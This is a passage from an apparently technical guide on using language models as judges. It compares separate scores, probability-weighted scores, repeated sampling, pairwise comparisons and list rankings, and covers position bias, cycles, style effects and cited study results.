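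Many judging prompts ask the model for a short explanation before the score, and each sentence it writes narrows down which numbers can follow. Once it has called an essay well argued but repetitive, a 4 may be almost certain. Wang and colleagues measured this effect on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. On a nine-point scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities for a single answer averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 points after one.

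This sharpening did not produce more ties. GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers in 13% of pairs after an explanation, compared with 17% without one. But the sharpening removes most of the information in the less likely scores, which could otherwise help separate tied items.

### What happened when GPT-5 compared the answers it had tied

The GPT-5 judge that Landesberg tested on the 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts scored each answer from 0 to 100 and replied with only the number. It used about 20 different values, roughly as many as scoring in multiples of five would produce. Two answers to the same prompt tied 66.5% of the time, compared with 16.1% in the reference.

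Twenty values can separate far more answers than that. If GPT-5 had assigned all of them at random and equally often, only 5% of pairs would have tied. The ties occurred because GPT-5 gave the answers to a prompt the same few scores. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two answers shared the top score for 99% of prompts, so the winner was nearly always picked at random from the tied answers.

Adjusting the scores afterwards can't break ties, because any formula that turns one 85 into an 80 does the same to every other 85. Landesberg fitted such corrections for five judges. The pooled correlation with the reference rose by about 23% on average, but recovery did not rise, so the judges' picks were no better.

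Direct comparison worked much better. Landesberg gave GPT-5 7,000 pairs of answers and asked which was better, allowing a tie only if the two were truly indistinguishable. On the same pairs, the two methods did as follows:

| Measure | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Pair accuracy, half credit for ties | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

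In 3,662 of the pairs, both answers got the same score although the reference preferred one of them. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference put the two answers close together and 94.1% when the reference put them far apart.

The sample included 500 easy control pairs, in which one answer was deliberately bad. These pairs raise the overall recovery figures, probably for both methods, because scores also separate good answers from bad ones well. In the wider benchmark, scores correctly ordered 98.2% of such pairs that did not tie. The 3,662 tied pairs are the better evidence that ties hide differences the model can detect.

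GPT-5's 78.5% was just above the 75% needed to break even on ρ in the ten-essay example. If that 78.5% leaves out the few pairs GPT-5 still called ties, giving those half credit lowers it to 77.9%, still above 75%. The settings differ, but GPT-5's less accurate scores and larger tied groups both lower the break-even point, so even the 66.3% on the closest answers might have been enough.

Choosing the best of four answers is harder, because the judge has to combine several comparisons. Landesberg first tried this with whatever comparisons were already available for 3,741 prompts, and recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. Almost none of those prompts had all six possible comparisons, though. A stricter test compared every pair of answers and gave the opposite result:

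| Judge | Prompts | Recovery from scores | Recovery from all six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. With so few prompts, the size of these differences is very uncertain. GPT-5's scores recovered 79.8% here but only 21.0% in the main benchmark, so the small test does not simply repeat the large one. Even so, a judge that is good at comparing two answers may not be better at choosing among four.

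Scores and comparisons can conflict even without ties. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports cases in which a judge scores one answer lower than another but prefers it in a direct comparison.

### The probability-weighted score

There are two possible reasons GPT-5 could separate answers it had given the same score. It may have detected the difference when it scored each answer but lost it by writing a single number, or it may have detected the difference only when given the answers together. The probabilities a model assigns to possible scores help distinguish these explanations, because the model produces them from one item at a time.

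The probability-weighted score is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability:

weighted score = Σ k × pₖ

where k runs over the points of the scale. If the model gives some probability to tokens that are not scores, the program drops them and rescales the rest to add up to 1. For the two essays that both got a 4, the calculation is:

- C: 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.25
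- G: 3 × 0.35 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.70

The tie disappears, and C ranks above G, as it did in the panel's ordering. The teacher needs no extra calls to the model.

Wang and colleagues tested how often this average picks the better of two answers, compared with taking the most likely score. They used GPT-4o and three small open models on RewardBench and on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human votes on the answers. Ties earned half credit. The average did better in 92 of 120 cases, which covered separate scoring, scoring two answers together and choosing between them. For separate scoring alone it won 33 of 40 cases, including 19 of the 20 without an explanation first. The accuracy of separate scores without an explanation was:

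| Judge | Test | Most likely score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% |

Nearly all the gain on RewardBench came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the average picked the better answer 72% of the time. A coin flip would get 50%, so breaking the ties this way should add about 0.17 × 22, or 3.7 points, close to the 4.0 points observed. Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35% of pairs, and the average was right on 69% of them. On pairs that did not tie, the two methods were almost equally accurate. So even when the models scored each answer alone, they had some information about which was better, and writing a single digit discarded it.

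A finer scale did not make the most likely scores more accurate. When Wang and colleagues replaced the nine-point scale with one from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 20% of RewardBench pairs, up from 17%, and their accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Llama-3.1-8B's ties fell from 35% to 24%, but its accuracy did not improve. Rounding GPT-4o's probability-weighted average to the nearest whole number on the 99-point scale left only 3% of pairs tied and gave an accuracy of 86.5%. Users who need whole-number scores can therefore still benefit from the probabilities.

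The weighted average also treats every step on the scale as equal, so moving from 3 to 4 counts as much as from 4 to 5. Wang and colleagues tried several alternatives, including one that lowers an answer's average if the model gives much probability to low scores. This raised accuracy on RewardBench by only 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, so most of the benefit comes from using the probabilities at all.

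Having the judge explain before it scores makes the weighted score less useful, as the narrower probabilities would suggest. Across the four judges, leaving out the explanation raised RewardBench accuracy by 6.5 points on average with weighted scores and by 1.4 points with the most likely score. Most of this gain came from the small models. For GPT-4o, accuracy with the weighted score rose only from 87.4% to 88.0%, and the most likely score was more accurate with an explanation (85.1% against 84.0%). Landesberg also found that step-by-step reasoning before the score lowered accuracy, from 39% to 35% on 300 prompts. But Wang and colleagues tried only one style of explanation in each format. None of their judges was trained to reason at length before answering, as many current models are, so their results are weak evidence about how such models would do.

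The token probabilities also don't measure how likely the judge is to be right. Landesberg compared them with outcomes on 490 pairs. When the judge's probability for answer A averaged 98%, A was better only 61% of the time. Probabilities this overconfident can still help to order items.

The method works only if the user can see the probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma can read them. For a model hosted by a company, access depends on the programming interface (API). Wang and colleagues obtained the probabilities for GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but a company may offer them for one model and not another, or only for the few most likely tokens, so users need to check the documentation for the exact model and settings.

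### Averaging repeated scores

A user who can't get the probabilities can estimate the same average by sampling several scores at a temperature above zero. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe an earlier method, G-Eval, that drew 20 scores per text from GPT-4 to do this.

A few samples give only a rough estimate. The true averages of essays C and G differ by 0.55. With five samples of each, the standard error of the measured difference is 0.37, so the essays could easily tie or come out in the wrong order. With 20 samples of each, it falls to 0.19, but the teacher would need 200 calls instead of 10 to score ten essays. That is more than the 90 calls needed to compare every pair in both presentation orders.

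When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer on 500 prompts, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy in choosing the winner rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. A low tie rate alone is therefore poor evidence that a judge can tell items apart.

In a simulation, Landesberg got most of that improvement with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20, reaching 51.0% accuracy. The simulation scored each answer once and stopped if there was a clear winner. Otherwise, it gave more scores only to the top two answers, up to three each.

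When the judge reasons before scoring, averaging the scores from several runs captures variation that the probabilities from a single run miss. The score may be almost certain after one explanation, but another run can produce a different explanation and a different score. Neither method removes a preference that affects every run in the same way, such as a preference for the first option in the marking guide. Shuffling the options between runs reduces that particular preference without requiring more runs.

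## How is a list turned into an order, and what errors does that add?

GPT-5 could usually pick the better of two answers that it had given the same score, so ranking may help when scores are bunched together. But a judge's ranking also depends on things unrelated to quality, such as the order in which the prompt presents the items. One prompt is rarely enough to get a dependable order, and some errors remain however many times the ranking is repeated.

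### From one prompt to an averaged order

Suppose the teacher wants to rank the best five essays, A, C, E, G and I. A program labels the essays, shuffles them, and asks the judge to list all the labels from best to worst. The labels should not reveal who wrote each essay. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (Theerthala, 2025) used blind ranking for this reason when it had language models rank several systems' answers to 504 personal finance questions.

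The program then checks the reply, because judges sometimes skip a label, repeat one or invent one. A simple repair keeps the first appearance of each label, deletes invented ones, and places the missing essays at the bottom, giving each the average of the remaining ranks. If the judge returns eight of ten essays, the other two each get a rank of 9.5. Adding the missing essays in the order they were presented would be worse, because part of the ranking would then depend on the shuffle.

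Some systems avoid repairs by reading the ranking from the model's probabilities. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, sorted the items by how likely the model was to write each item's label next. This always gives a complete ranking but, like the probability-weighted score, needs access to the probabilities.

Next, the program converts each list position into a score. An item in position r among n items gets

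(n − r) / (n − 1)

so the first item gets 1 and the last gets 0. The score is the share of the other items in the list that rank below this one. The program repeats the whole process with new shuffles and averages the scores. Say three shuffles go like this:

| Shuffle | Presentation order | Judge's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, I, E, A, G | E > C > A > I > G |
| 2 | A, G, C, I, E | A > E > C > G > I |
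| 3 | G, E, I, C, A | E > A > G > C > I |

| Essay | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 | Shuffle 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| G | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| I | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

All three rankings contain mistakes, but the averages put the essays in the panel's order: E, A, C, G, I. Every mistake in this invented case favours the essay that appeared earlier in the prompt, and reshuffling changes which essay appears earlier. Averaging can't remove a mistake that the judge makes in every shuffle, such as preferring a longer essay to a better one.

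*Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this approach permutation self-consistency. Its method picks the order with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the individual rankings, rather than averaging positions. In the example, this gives the same order, with four disagreements in total. The paper tested the method on tasks with a known answer, such as sorting ten arithmetic expressions by value. Combining 20 shuffles raised Kendall's τ from 0.835 to 0.896 with GPT-4 and from 0.640 to 0.752 with GPT-3.5. Across the paper's tests, five shuffles gave about two thirds of the benefit of twenty. Reciprocal rank fusion, another common way of combining rankings, achieved 93.5% of the improvement on average, so the choice of formula mattered much less than the shuffling.

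### Sets too long for one prompt

A thousand essays are too many to rank in one prompt. Search systems, which start with a rough order, often use a sliding window. With a hundred documents, the judge might rank the bottom twenty, move up ten places, rank the twenty documents now in the window, and continue to the top. A good document can move from the bottom to the top in one pass, so if the judge made no mistakes, the best ten would finish at the top in the right order. The rest would be only partly sorted, because each window leaves ten documents behind. This doesn't affect NDCG@10, but it can lower ρ over the whole set.

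Sorting with a pivot needs no starting order. The program picks one essay as the pivot, has the judge compare every other essay with it, and splits them into a better group and a worse group. It then does the same within each group. This takes far fewer comparisons than judging every pair, but one wrong answer can put an essay in the wrong group, and the judge never compares that essay with those in the other group.

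Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a related shortcut to add language models to a leaderboard. Their method first matches a new model against one near the middle, then against a stronger or weaker one depending on the result. Placing a model on a leaderboard of 20 takes five matches instead of 19, and the final rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from a full tournament. Each match covered many prompts, so one bad judgment had little effect, whereas a match between two essays may rest on a single judgment.

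Another option is to rank many short lists and join them. The lists have to overlap, because a position only shows how an item compares with others in the same list. Suppose the judge correctly ranks two separate groups of the teacher's essays as E > A > C and F > D > J. The two lists don't show that the panel placed A second of all ten essays and D ninth, since both are second in their own lists. A third list, C > H > F, connects the two groups. If its order is also right, every essay in the first group is better than every essay in the second.

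The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the items, then the best of those left, and so on. If each item i has a strength θᵢ, the probability of the ranking E > A > C is

e^θE / (e^θE + e^θA + e^θC) × e^θA / (e^θA + e^θC)

If the exponentials of three items' strengths are 4, 2 and 1, the probability of ranking the items in that order is 4/7 × 2/3, or 0.38. A program finds the strengths that make all the observed rankings most likely.

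Adding the same amount to every strength in a list leaves these probabilities unchanged. If no chain of shared items connects two groups, the rankings can't determine how far apart the groups are. Software may still print strengths for every item, but its default settings will determine the gap between the groups.

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) used the Plackett–Luce model to rank 10,000 texts by how strongly they expressed a given human value, such as benevolence. They mainly compared texts in pairs rather than in longer lists, because pairs gave the best balance between reliability and effort. To place a new text, they ranked it against texts whose strengths they already knew, so that the new ranking shared items with the old ones.

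In 2026, a blogger used Claude Opus 4.6 to rank posts from a writing residency, eight at a time, based on the first 4,000 characters of each. A Bradley–Terry model combined the lists into one ranking. After a first round, the blogger ran more lists with the posts that seemed likely to reach the top ten. The blogger's own post fell from second place to tenth during this process. In the final ranking, the posts from fourth to tenth place were within 0.08 standard deviations of each other. In resampling, the post in 19th place stayed in the top twenty 90% of the time, and the post in 20th place only 22%. There was no human ranking to compare with, so these numbers measure the stability of Claude's ranking, not its accuracy.

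The 28 pairs in a list of eight items all come from one reply, so anything that distorts the reply can affect many of them at once. Resampling whole lists therefore estimates the uncertainty more accurately than resampling pairs.

Both models also assume that the preference between two items doesn't depend on what else is in the list. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with Llama-3 models ranking three answers at a time. Replacing one answer reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 11% of cases when the replaced answer came last in the prompt, and in 14% to 17% when it came first. Grouping the items differently each time averages out some of this effect but requires more lists.

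### Presentation order and long lists

Bito and colleagues measured how much rankings change when only the presentation order does. Three open models with three to seven billion parameters each ranked the same 25 films or books for a user in 20 different shuffles. The rankings came straight from the probabilities, so sampling played no part. Here is how closely repeated rankings agreed:

| Method | Kendall's τ between repeats |
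|---|---|
| One ranking | 0.58 to 0.70 |
| Three shuffles combined | 0.72 to 0.80 |
| Pick the best item, remove it, reshuffle the rest, repeat | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Statistical correction for position | 0.06 to 0.12 |

With one ranking, reshuffling the items reversed 15% to 21% of the pairs. Picking one item at a time was the most stable method, but it needed 25 calls per list.

The statistical correction, STELLA, estimates how each place in the prompt affects an item's chances and adjusts for it. In the setting Bito and colleagues examined most closely, it made an item's chance of reaching the top five depend less on its place in the prompt, but individual items still moved so much that two rankings of the same list had almost nothing in common. More repeatable rankings were not necessarily more accurate, though. STELLA was also the best method at getting an item the user later chose into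 the top five, and combining three shuffles made the rankings much more stable but changed that success rate by less than two percentage points in either direction.

The direction of the bias varies between models. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models Bito and colleagues tested, favoured items near the end of the prompt. When Tang and colleagues gave models twenty search passages, GPT-3.5 seemed to make little use of anything after the fifteenth. It also changed the order of pairs from the middle of the prompt more often than pairs near the ends, while GPT-4 most often reordered pairs near the end. A correction that works for one model may therefore fail for another. Those versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could accept only about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, so the fifteen-passage limit probably doesn't apply to current models, which accept far longer prompts. Users can check their own model for position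 bias by having it rank one of their lists in several shuffled orders.

Shorter lists give the judge fewer items to overlook, but the user has to merge more of them. Another remedy is to train the model on shuffled lists. RankVicuna, a ranking model trained this way, gained only 0.4% from combining its rankings of shuffled versions of a list, while GPT-4 gained 5%, probably because order already affected RankVicuna less. But *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) notes that such training made rankings less effective overall in earlier work.

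Pairwise comparisons also depend on the order in which the two items are shown. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models choose the more relevant of two search passages, without allowing ties. Swapping the passages reversed the choice in 24% to 45% of pairs. Even when one passage was among the best for the query and the other was irrelevant, the choice reversed nearly a third of the time. In about 75% of all reversals, the model gave its choice a probability above 95% in both orders.

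The usual remedy is to count such contradictions as ties, as Shibata and Miyamura did. In Yu and colleagues' test, 85% to 93% of the remaining verdicts were correct. But a judge that ties on up to 45% of pairs leaves many items unordered, much as a judge that bunches its scores does.

Some models' probabilities are more informative than others'. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, tested JEV, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. They compared it with GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, on eight tasks. When they asked each question once, JEV's probabilities matched its rate of agreement with human coders more closely than Luna's matched Luna's own rate, on all eight. With a well-calibrated judge, a user might save calls by repeating only the uncertain pairs in the opposite order.

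### Cycles

A judge may prefer essay A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any ranking of the three essays must contradict at least one of these judgments. A single list can't contain such a cycle, but the same inconsistency can appear as disagreement between lists.

How often cycles occur depends heavily on the judge. Xu and colleagues looked for them among three models' answers to the same prompt. Tripathi and colleagues did the same with chatbot answers, and *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) with long answers to questions:

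| Judge | Share of triples that form a cycle | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21% to 23% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4% to 8% | Xu and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.8% | Tripathi and colleagues |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.6% | Tripathi and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |

Choosing the winner of each pair among three items by coin flip produces a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not far from guessing. Cycle rates also depend on the items, which differ from study to study, and closely matched items produce more cycles. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was 4% when the three models being compared differed clearly in strength and 8% when all three were similar.

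Presentation order causes many of these cycles but not all. GPT-4-Turbo produced some even when it made the same choices in both orders. Xu and colleagues suggest it may apply different criteria to different pairs. A judge might prefer A to B for clarity, B to C for detail, and C to A for tone.

Users can count cycles without any reference ordering. If a judge has compared every pair among n items and item i won sᵢ comparisons, the number of cycles of three is

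T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

Suppose ten essays win 9, 8, 7, 5, 5, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons. The formula gives 120 − 119 = 1 cycle, which is among the three essays with five wins. Ten items can form at most 40 cycles. The coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by the maximum, is therefore 1 − 1/40 = 0.975.

A judge can have a high coefficient and still rank items wrongly. For example, one that always prefers the longer essay never produces a cycle. A high coefficient also doesn't mean that another run would give the same ranking. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) tested small Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models on ranking homeless households and emergency patients by urgency. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings agreed best from run to run.

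Rankings can also differ between runs because each run compares too few pairs. In the earlier study of St. Louis households, Pokharel and colleagues compared a random 40% of pairs in each run and found the resulting rankings extremely inconsistent. Their 2026 simulation used 30 items and held the judge's answers fixed. The τ between rankings from different random fifths of the pairs was only about 0.55. If a judge produces few cycles but its rankings change between runs, comparing more pairs may solve the problem.

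Asking about each pair in both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44% compared with choosing the order at random. It slightly increased cycles for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose preferences mostly cancelled out and left near-ties. A checklist of criteria slightly reduced cycles, while step-by-step reasoning and a tie option each increased them.

The main remedy is to compare each item with many others and fit a Bradley–Terry model. AlpacaEval, a popular test of chatbots, compares every model with a single baseline. When Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models using each in turn as the baseline, only 20% kept the same rank throughout. Comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised ρ with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.950 to 0.964 and τ from 0.821 to 0.863. With so few models, these gains may be partly due to chance.

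Bradley–Terry treats cycles as random noise around one true order, which isn't always correct. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that, in every combination of model and dataset tested, inconsistencies in the models' preferences were too systematic to be noise. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that models' moral judgments often fit no single order. The problem could be milder in essay grading, which may involve fewer conflicting criteria than moral dilemmas do. But when a judge switches criteria, more comparisons will only give a more precise average of several orders.

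A further result, from Pokharel and colleagues' 2026 study, is weak evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. In their version of the model, which spaces items evenly by strength, the share of triples that form cycles falls quickly as the number of items grows. In their real data, the share stayed about constant. But they drew their smaller sets of households at random from the larger ones, so a random triple was equally likely to form a cycle in either, and the share would have stayed constant whatever caused the cycles.

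### Choosing between equals

Separating close items is an advantage only if they really differ. Tripathi and colleagues gave four open models pairs of answers that both followed every formatting instruction in the prompt. One answer in each pair had a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, but the models had to judge only the formatting. They called a tie in just 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, although the prompt allowed ties. When they scored the answers separately, they gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of pairs.

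This shows that a judge picking a winner is not evidence that one answer is better. It doesn't show that scoring is better at detecting equal quality in general, because bunched scores also produce ties between unequal answers, as they did with GPT-5.

Ranking the items several times in shuffled order can reveal some false distinctions. If each of two essays ranks above the other in about half the lists, the user can treat them as tied. With a Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce model, the user can treat two items as tied when the difference between their strengths is small compared with its uncertainty, as with the blog posts in fourth to tenth place. Neither check detects the error when a judge consistently ranks one of two equally good answers higher because of its style.

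### Surface features

To test how much style matters, Tripathi and colleagues had judges compare pairs of chatbot answers, then rewrote the losing answer in one of those three styles without changing its facts. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judges scored each answer separately. Models with 70 billion parameters or more were no more resistant overall than models with three billion. Some of the reversals may have been fair, since nobody checked whether people also preferred the rewritten answers.

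A similar result came from a test with a clear right answer, in which one answer followed all the formatting instructions and the other broke at least one. Making the faulty answer sound more assertive made the two largest judges much worse at picking the correct answer in direct comparisons, especially when the faulty answer broke only one or two instructions. Their accuracy hardly changed when they scored each answer separately.

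Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that comparison can help or hurt depending on the items. They used ordinary chatbot answers from MT-Bench and 319 misleading pairs from a test called LLMBar, in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't do what the user asked. They also tried a remedy called PREPAIR, in which the judge first analyses each answer alone and then compares the two with those notes in front of it. The numbers are percentages of verdicts that matched the human ones:

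| Judge | Misleading: scores | Misleading: comparison | Misleading: PREPAIR | Ordinary: scores | Ordinary: comparison | Ordinary: PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

Ties probably explain part of the contrast. Jeong and colleagues used probability-weighted scores on the misleading pairs but plain scores on the ordinary ones, where two equal scores counted as a tie even if people had preferred one answer. The coarseness of plain scores may therefore account for some of comparison's lead on ordinary answers.

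Jeong and colleagues asked language model judges to describe the answers' strengths and weaknesses before choosing the better one, and read 100 explanations that ended in the wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chose it anyway.

PREPAIR works only if the judge writes its notes on each answer without the other answer in the prompt. When GPT-4o-mini wrote about each answer in turn with both in the prompt, its accuracy on misleading pairs was 68.7%, barely better than ordinary comparison. The separate notes take an extra call per answer, but a program can reuse them whenever that answer appears in a new pair. On ordinary answers, PREPAIR lowered accuracy by two to three points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. It made almost no difference to GPT-4o on either set, since that model lost only two points on misleading pairs by comparing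 the answers directly.

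## Why might comparing items order them better than scoring them?

Scores of 4 and 2 show which essay is better and by how much, while "C > G" shows only which is better. Anyone who has scores can sort them into a ranking, so asking for a ranking instead may seem to discard information. Ranking also adds position bias, cycles and false distinctions.

The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, makes this objection precise. Processing data can't add information about what the data measure. Any method that estimates quality from the order of the scores could also start from the scores and sort them first, so the best estimate from the scores is at least as good as the best estimate from their order.

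This holds for an order made by sorting scores, but it doesn't have to hold for an order that a judge gives directly, unless the judge silently scores each item and sorts the results. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether people compare items this way.

### Seven tasks, scored and compared

Shah and colleagues gave each of seven tasks to 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs. They randomly assigned each person to score or to compare. In the distance task, some people estimated the miles between two cities, while others chose which of two pairs of cities was farther apart. The researchers turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers from the same person was higher, and they counted a tie as half an error.

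In the 2014 paper, comparing had the lower error rate on every task. The gap was huge for city distances (17% against 46%) and tiny for advertising taglines (29% against 31%). But the same group later published different figures, in Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*:

| Task | Comparing, 2014 | Sorted scores, 2014 | Comparing, 2015 | Sorted scores, 2015 |
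|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Counts of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of images to a search | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so "error" there means how often people disagreed with each other.

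The most striking result from 2014 mostly disappears in the revision. The gaps between comparing and scoring are still large for circles and piano notes, which people judge by eye or ear. They are small for taglines and image relevance, the tasks most like grading. Scoring now does slightly better for taglines, and comparing does slightly better for image relevance.

Both answers in each sorted pair came from the same person, so a person's general leniency can't explain the remaining gaps. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare things by scoring them first. For example, someone can see that one circle is bigger than another without knowing what share of the box either one fills.

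Comparing was also faster than scoring on all seven tasks. In the revised figures, the median time for distances was 84 seconds when comparing and 144 when scoring, and for taglines it was 251 and 342. But if each item appeared in only one pair, people who compared gave half as many answers as people who scored, which could account for much of the difference in time.

### Do language models judge differently when they compare?

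Marks and Vollberg (2026) found in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* that the format can also change a model's judgments. They asked models to rate, from −50 to 50, how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. They then fitted curves in which the rating grows with the amount raised to some power. A power of 1 gives a straight line, while a power near 0 means that almost any win gets nearly the same rating.

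When GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated each amount in a separate prompt, the power was about 0.16 to 0.20. It rose to 0.34 to 0.56 when the prompt included the model's earlier ratings, and to 0.87 to 0.98 when the model rated all the amounts in one prompt.

With a flatter curve, £12 still gets a higher rating than £6, but the two ratings are closer together, so a smaller error can reverse their order. If £12 gets a 50, a power of 0.2 puts £6 at about 44, while a power of 0.98 puts it at about 25. An error of ten points could reverse the order at a power of 0.2 but not at 0.98.

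A model that rates items separately can also use the scale differently for different kinds of item, which does change the order. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings averaged 76% of the highest possible rating for wins of up to £2, but only 51% of the lowest possible rating for losses of £6 or more. Ranking these outcomes by the strength of feeling in the ratings would put the small wins above the large losses. Marks and Vollberg didn't test Gemini with all the amounts in one prompt. In the two models they did test that way, the tendency to rate wins more strongly than losses disappeared or slightly reversed.

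The experiment is evidence that rating items together can change a model's judgments. It is not evidence that doing so would put essays in a better order, because it involved feelings about money rather than grades, and the amounts in the prompt already gave the correct order of the wins.

*TrustJudge* reports evidence from grading that is harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-70B's scores from 1 to 5 conflicted with its own comparisons on 23.3% of pairs. That count includes pairs with equal scores but a clear winner in the comparison, which any coarse scale will produce. The rate fell to 14.9% with a finer scale, probability-weighted scores, and a method that used probabilities to decide the comparisons. The remaining conflicts are hard to attribute to coarse scores, and could come from random error or position bias.

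### Noise per judgment

Even if comparisons are right more often, each one carries less detail than a score. Shah and colleagues therefore asked which format gives better estimates of quality from the same number of judgments. They assumed that

score of item i = wᵢ + error, with standard deviation σ_c

comparison of i and j = the sign of (wᵢ − wⱼ + error), with standard deviation σ

where wᵢ is the true quality of item i. The comparison formula is Thurstone's model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry.

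Their Theorem 1 gives the worst-case error of the best possible method when a large number of judgments, n, is spread evenly over d items. With scores, the average squared error per item is dσ_c²/n. With comparisons, it lies between two multiples of dσ²/n, and neither multiple depends on n or d. The error shrinks as 1/n in both formats, so collecting more data doesn't favour either one. The choice depends on how noisy each judgment is and how widely the items differ in quality.

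For the theorem to guarantee that comparisons win, σ must be less than about a ninth of σ_c, and for it to guarantee that scores win, σ must be more than about 70 times σ_c. This gap is too wide for the theorem to settle most real choices. The 2015 paper tightened the bounds but left the exact boundary open. Lee and Courtade's *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* later improved the lower bounds and confirmed one direction of a conjecture by Shah and colleagues.

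The error also depends on which pairs the judges compare. By the 2015 bounds, the total squared error grows with the square of the number of items if the comparisons cover all pairs evenly, but at least with the cube if judges compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain.

When items are close in quality relative to the noise, a standard calculation shows that each comparison carries 2/π, or 64%, of the information in an equally noisy numeric difference. With many items and equal numbers of judgments, comparisons therefore give better estimates of quality than scores do when σ is below about 1.13σ_c. If a judge compared two items by silently scoring both, the errors of the two scores would combine to make σ equal to √2σ_c, or 1.41σ_c, and scores would give the better estimates. When σ is between 1.13σ_c and 1.41σ_c, comparisons pick the better item more often than sorted scores do,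 but scores still give better estimates of quality. A small lead in pair accuracy therefore doesn't justify switching to comparisons if the aim is to estimate quality.

Shah and colleagues also pooled the answers of five people at a time:

| Task | τ with true order: comparing | τ with true order: scoring | Squared error: comparing | Squared error: scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.277 | 0.129 | 0.358 | 0.350 |
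| Piano notes | 0.513 | 0.304 | 0.444 | 0.508 |
| Distances | 0.547 | 0.085 | 0.168 | 0.330 |

Comparing gave the better order on all three tasks, but the result for distances looks odd. A τ of 0.085 means that about 46% of pairs are in the wrong order, which matches the error rate reported for individuals in 2014 but not the revised rate of 20%. People may have used such different scales that averaging their estimates destroyed most of the order, or the researchers may have corrected the individual error rates but not the pooled results, which are the same in both papers.

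### When each call has its own standard
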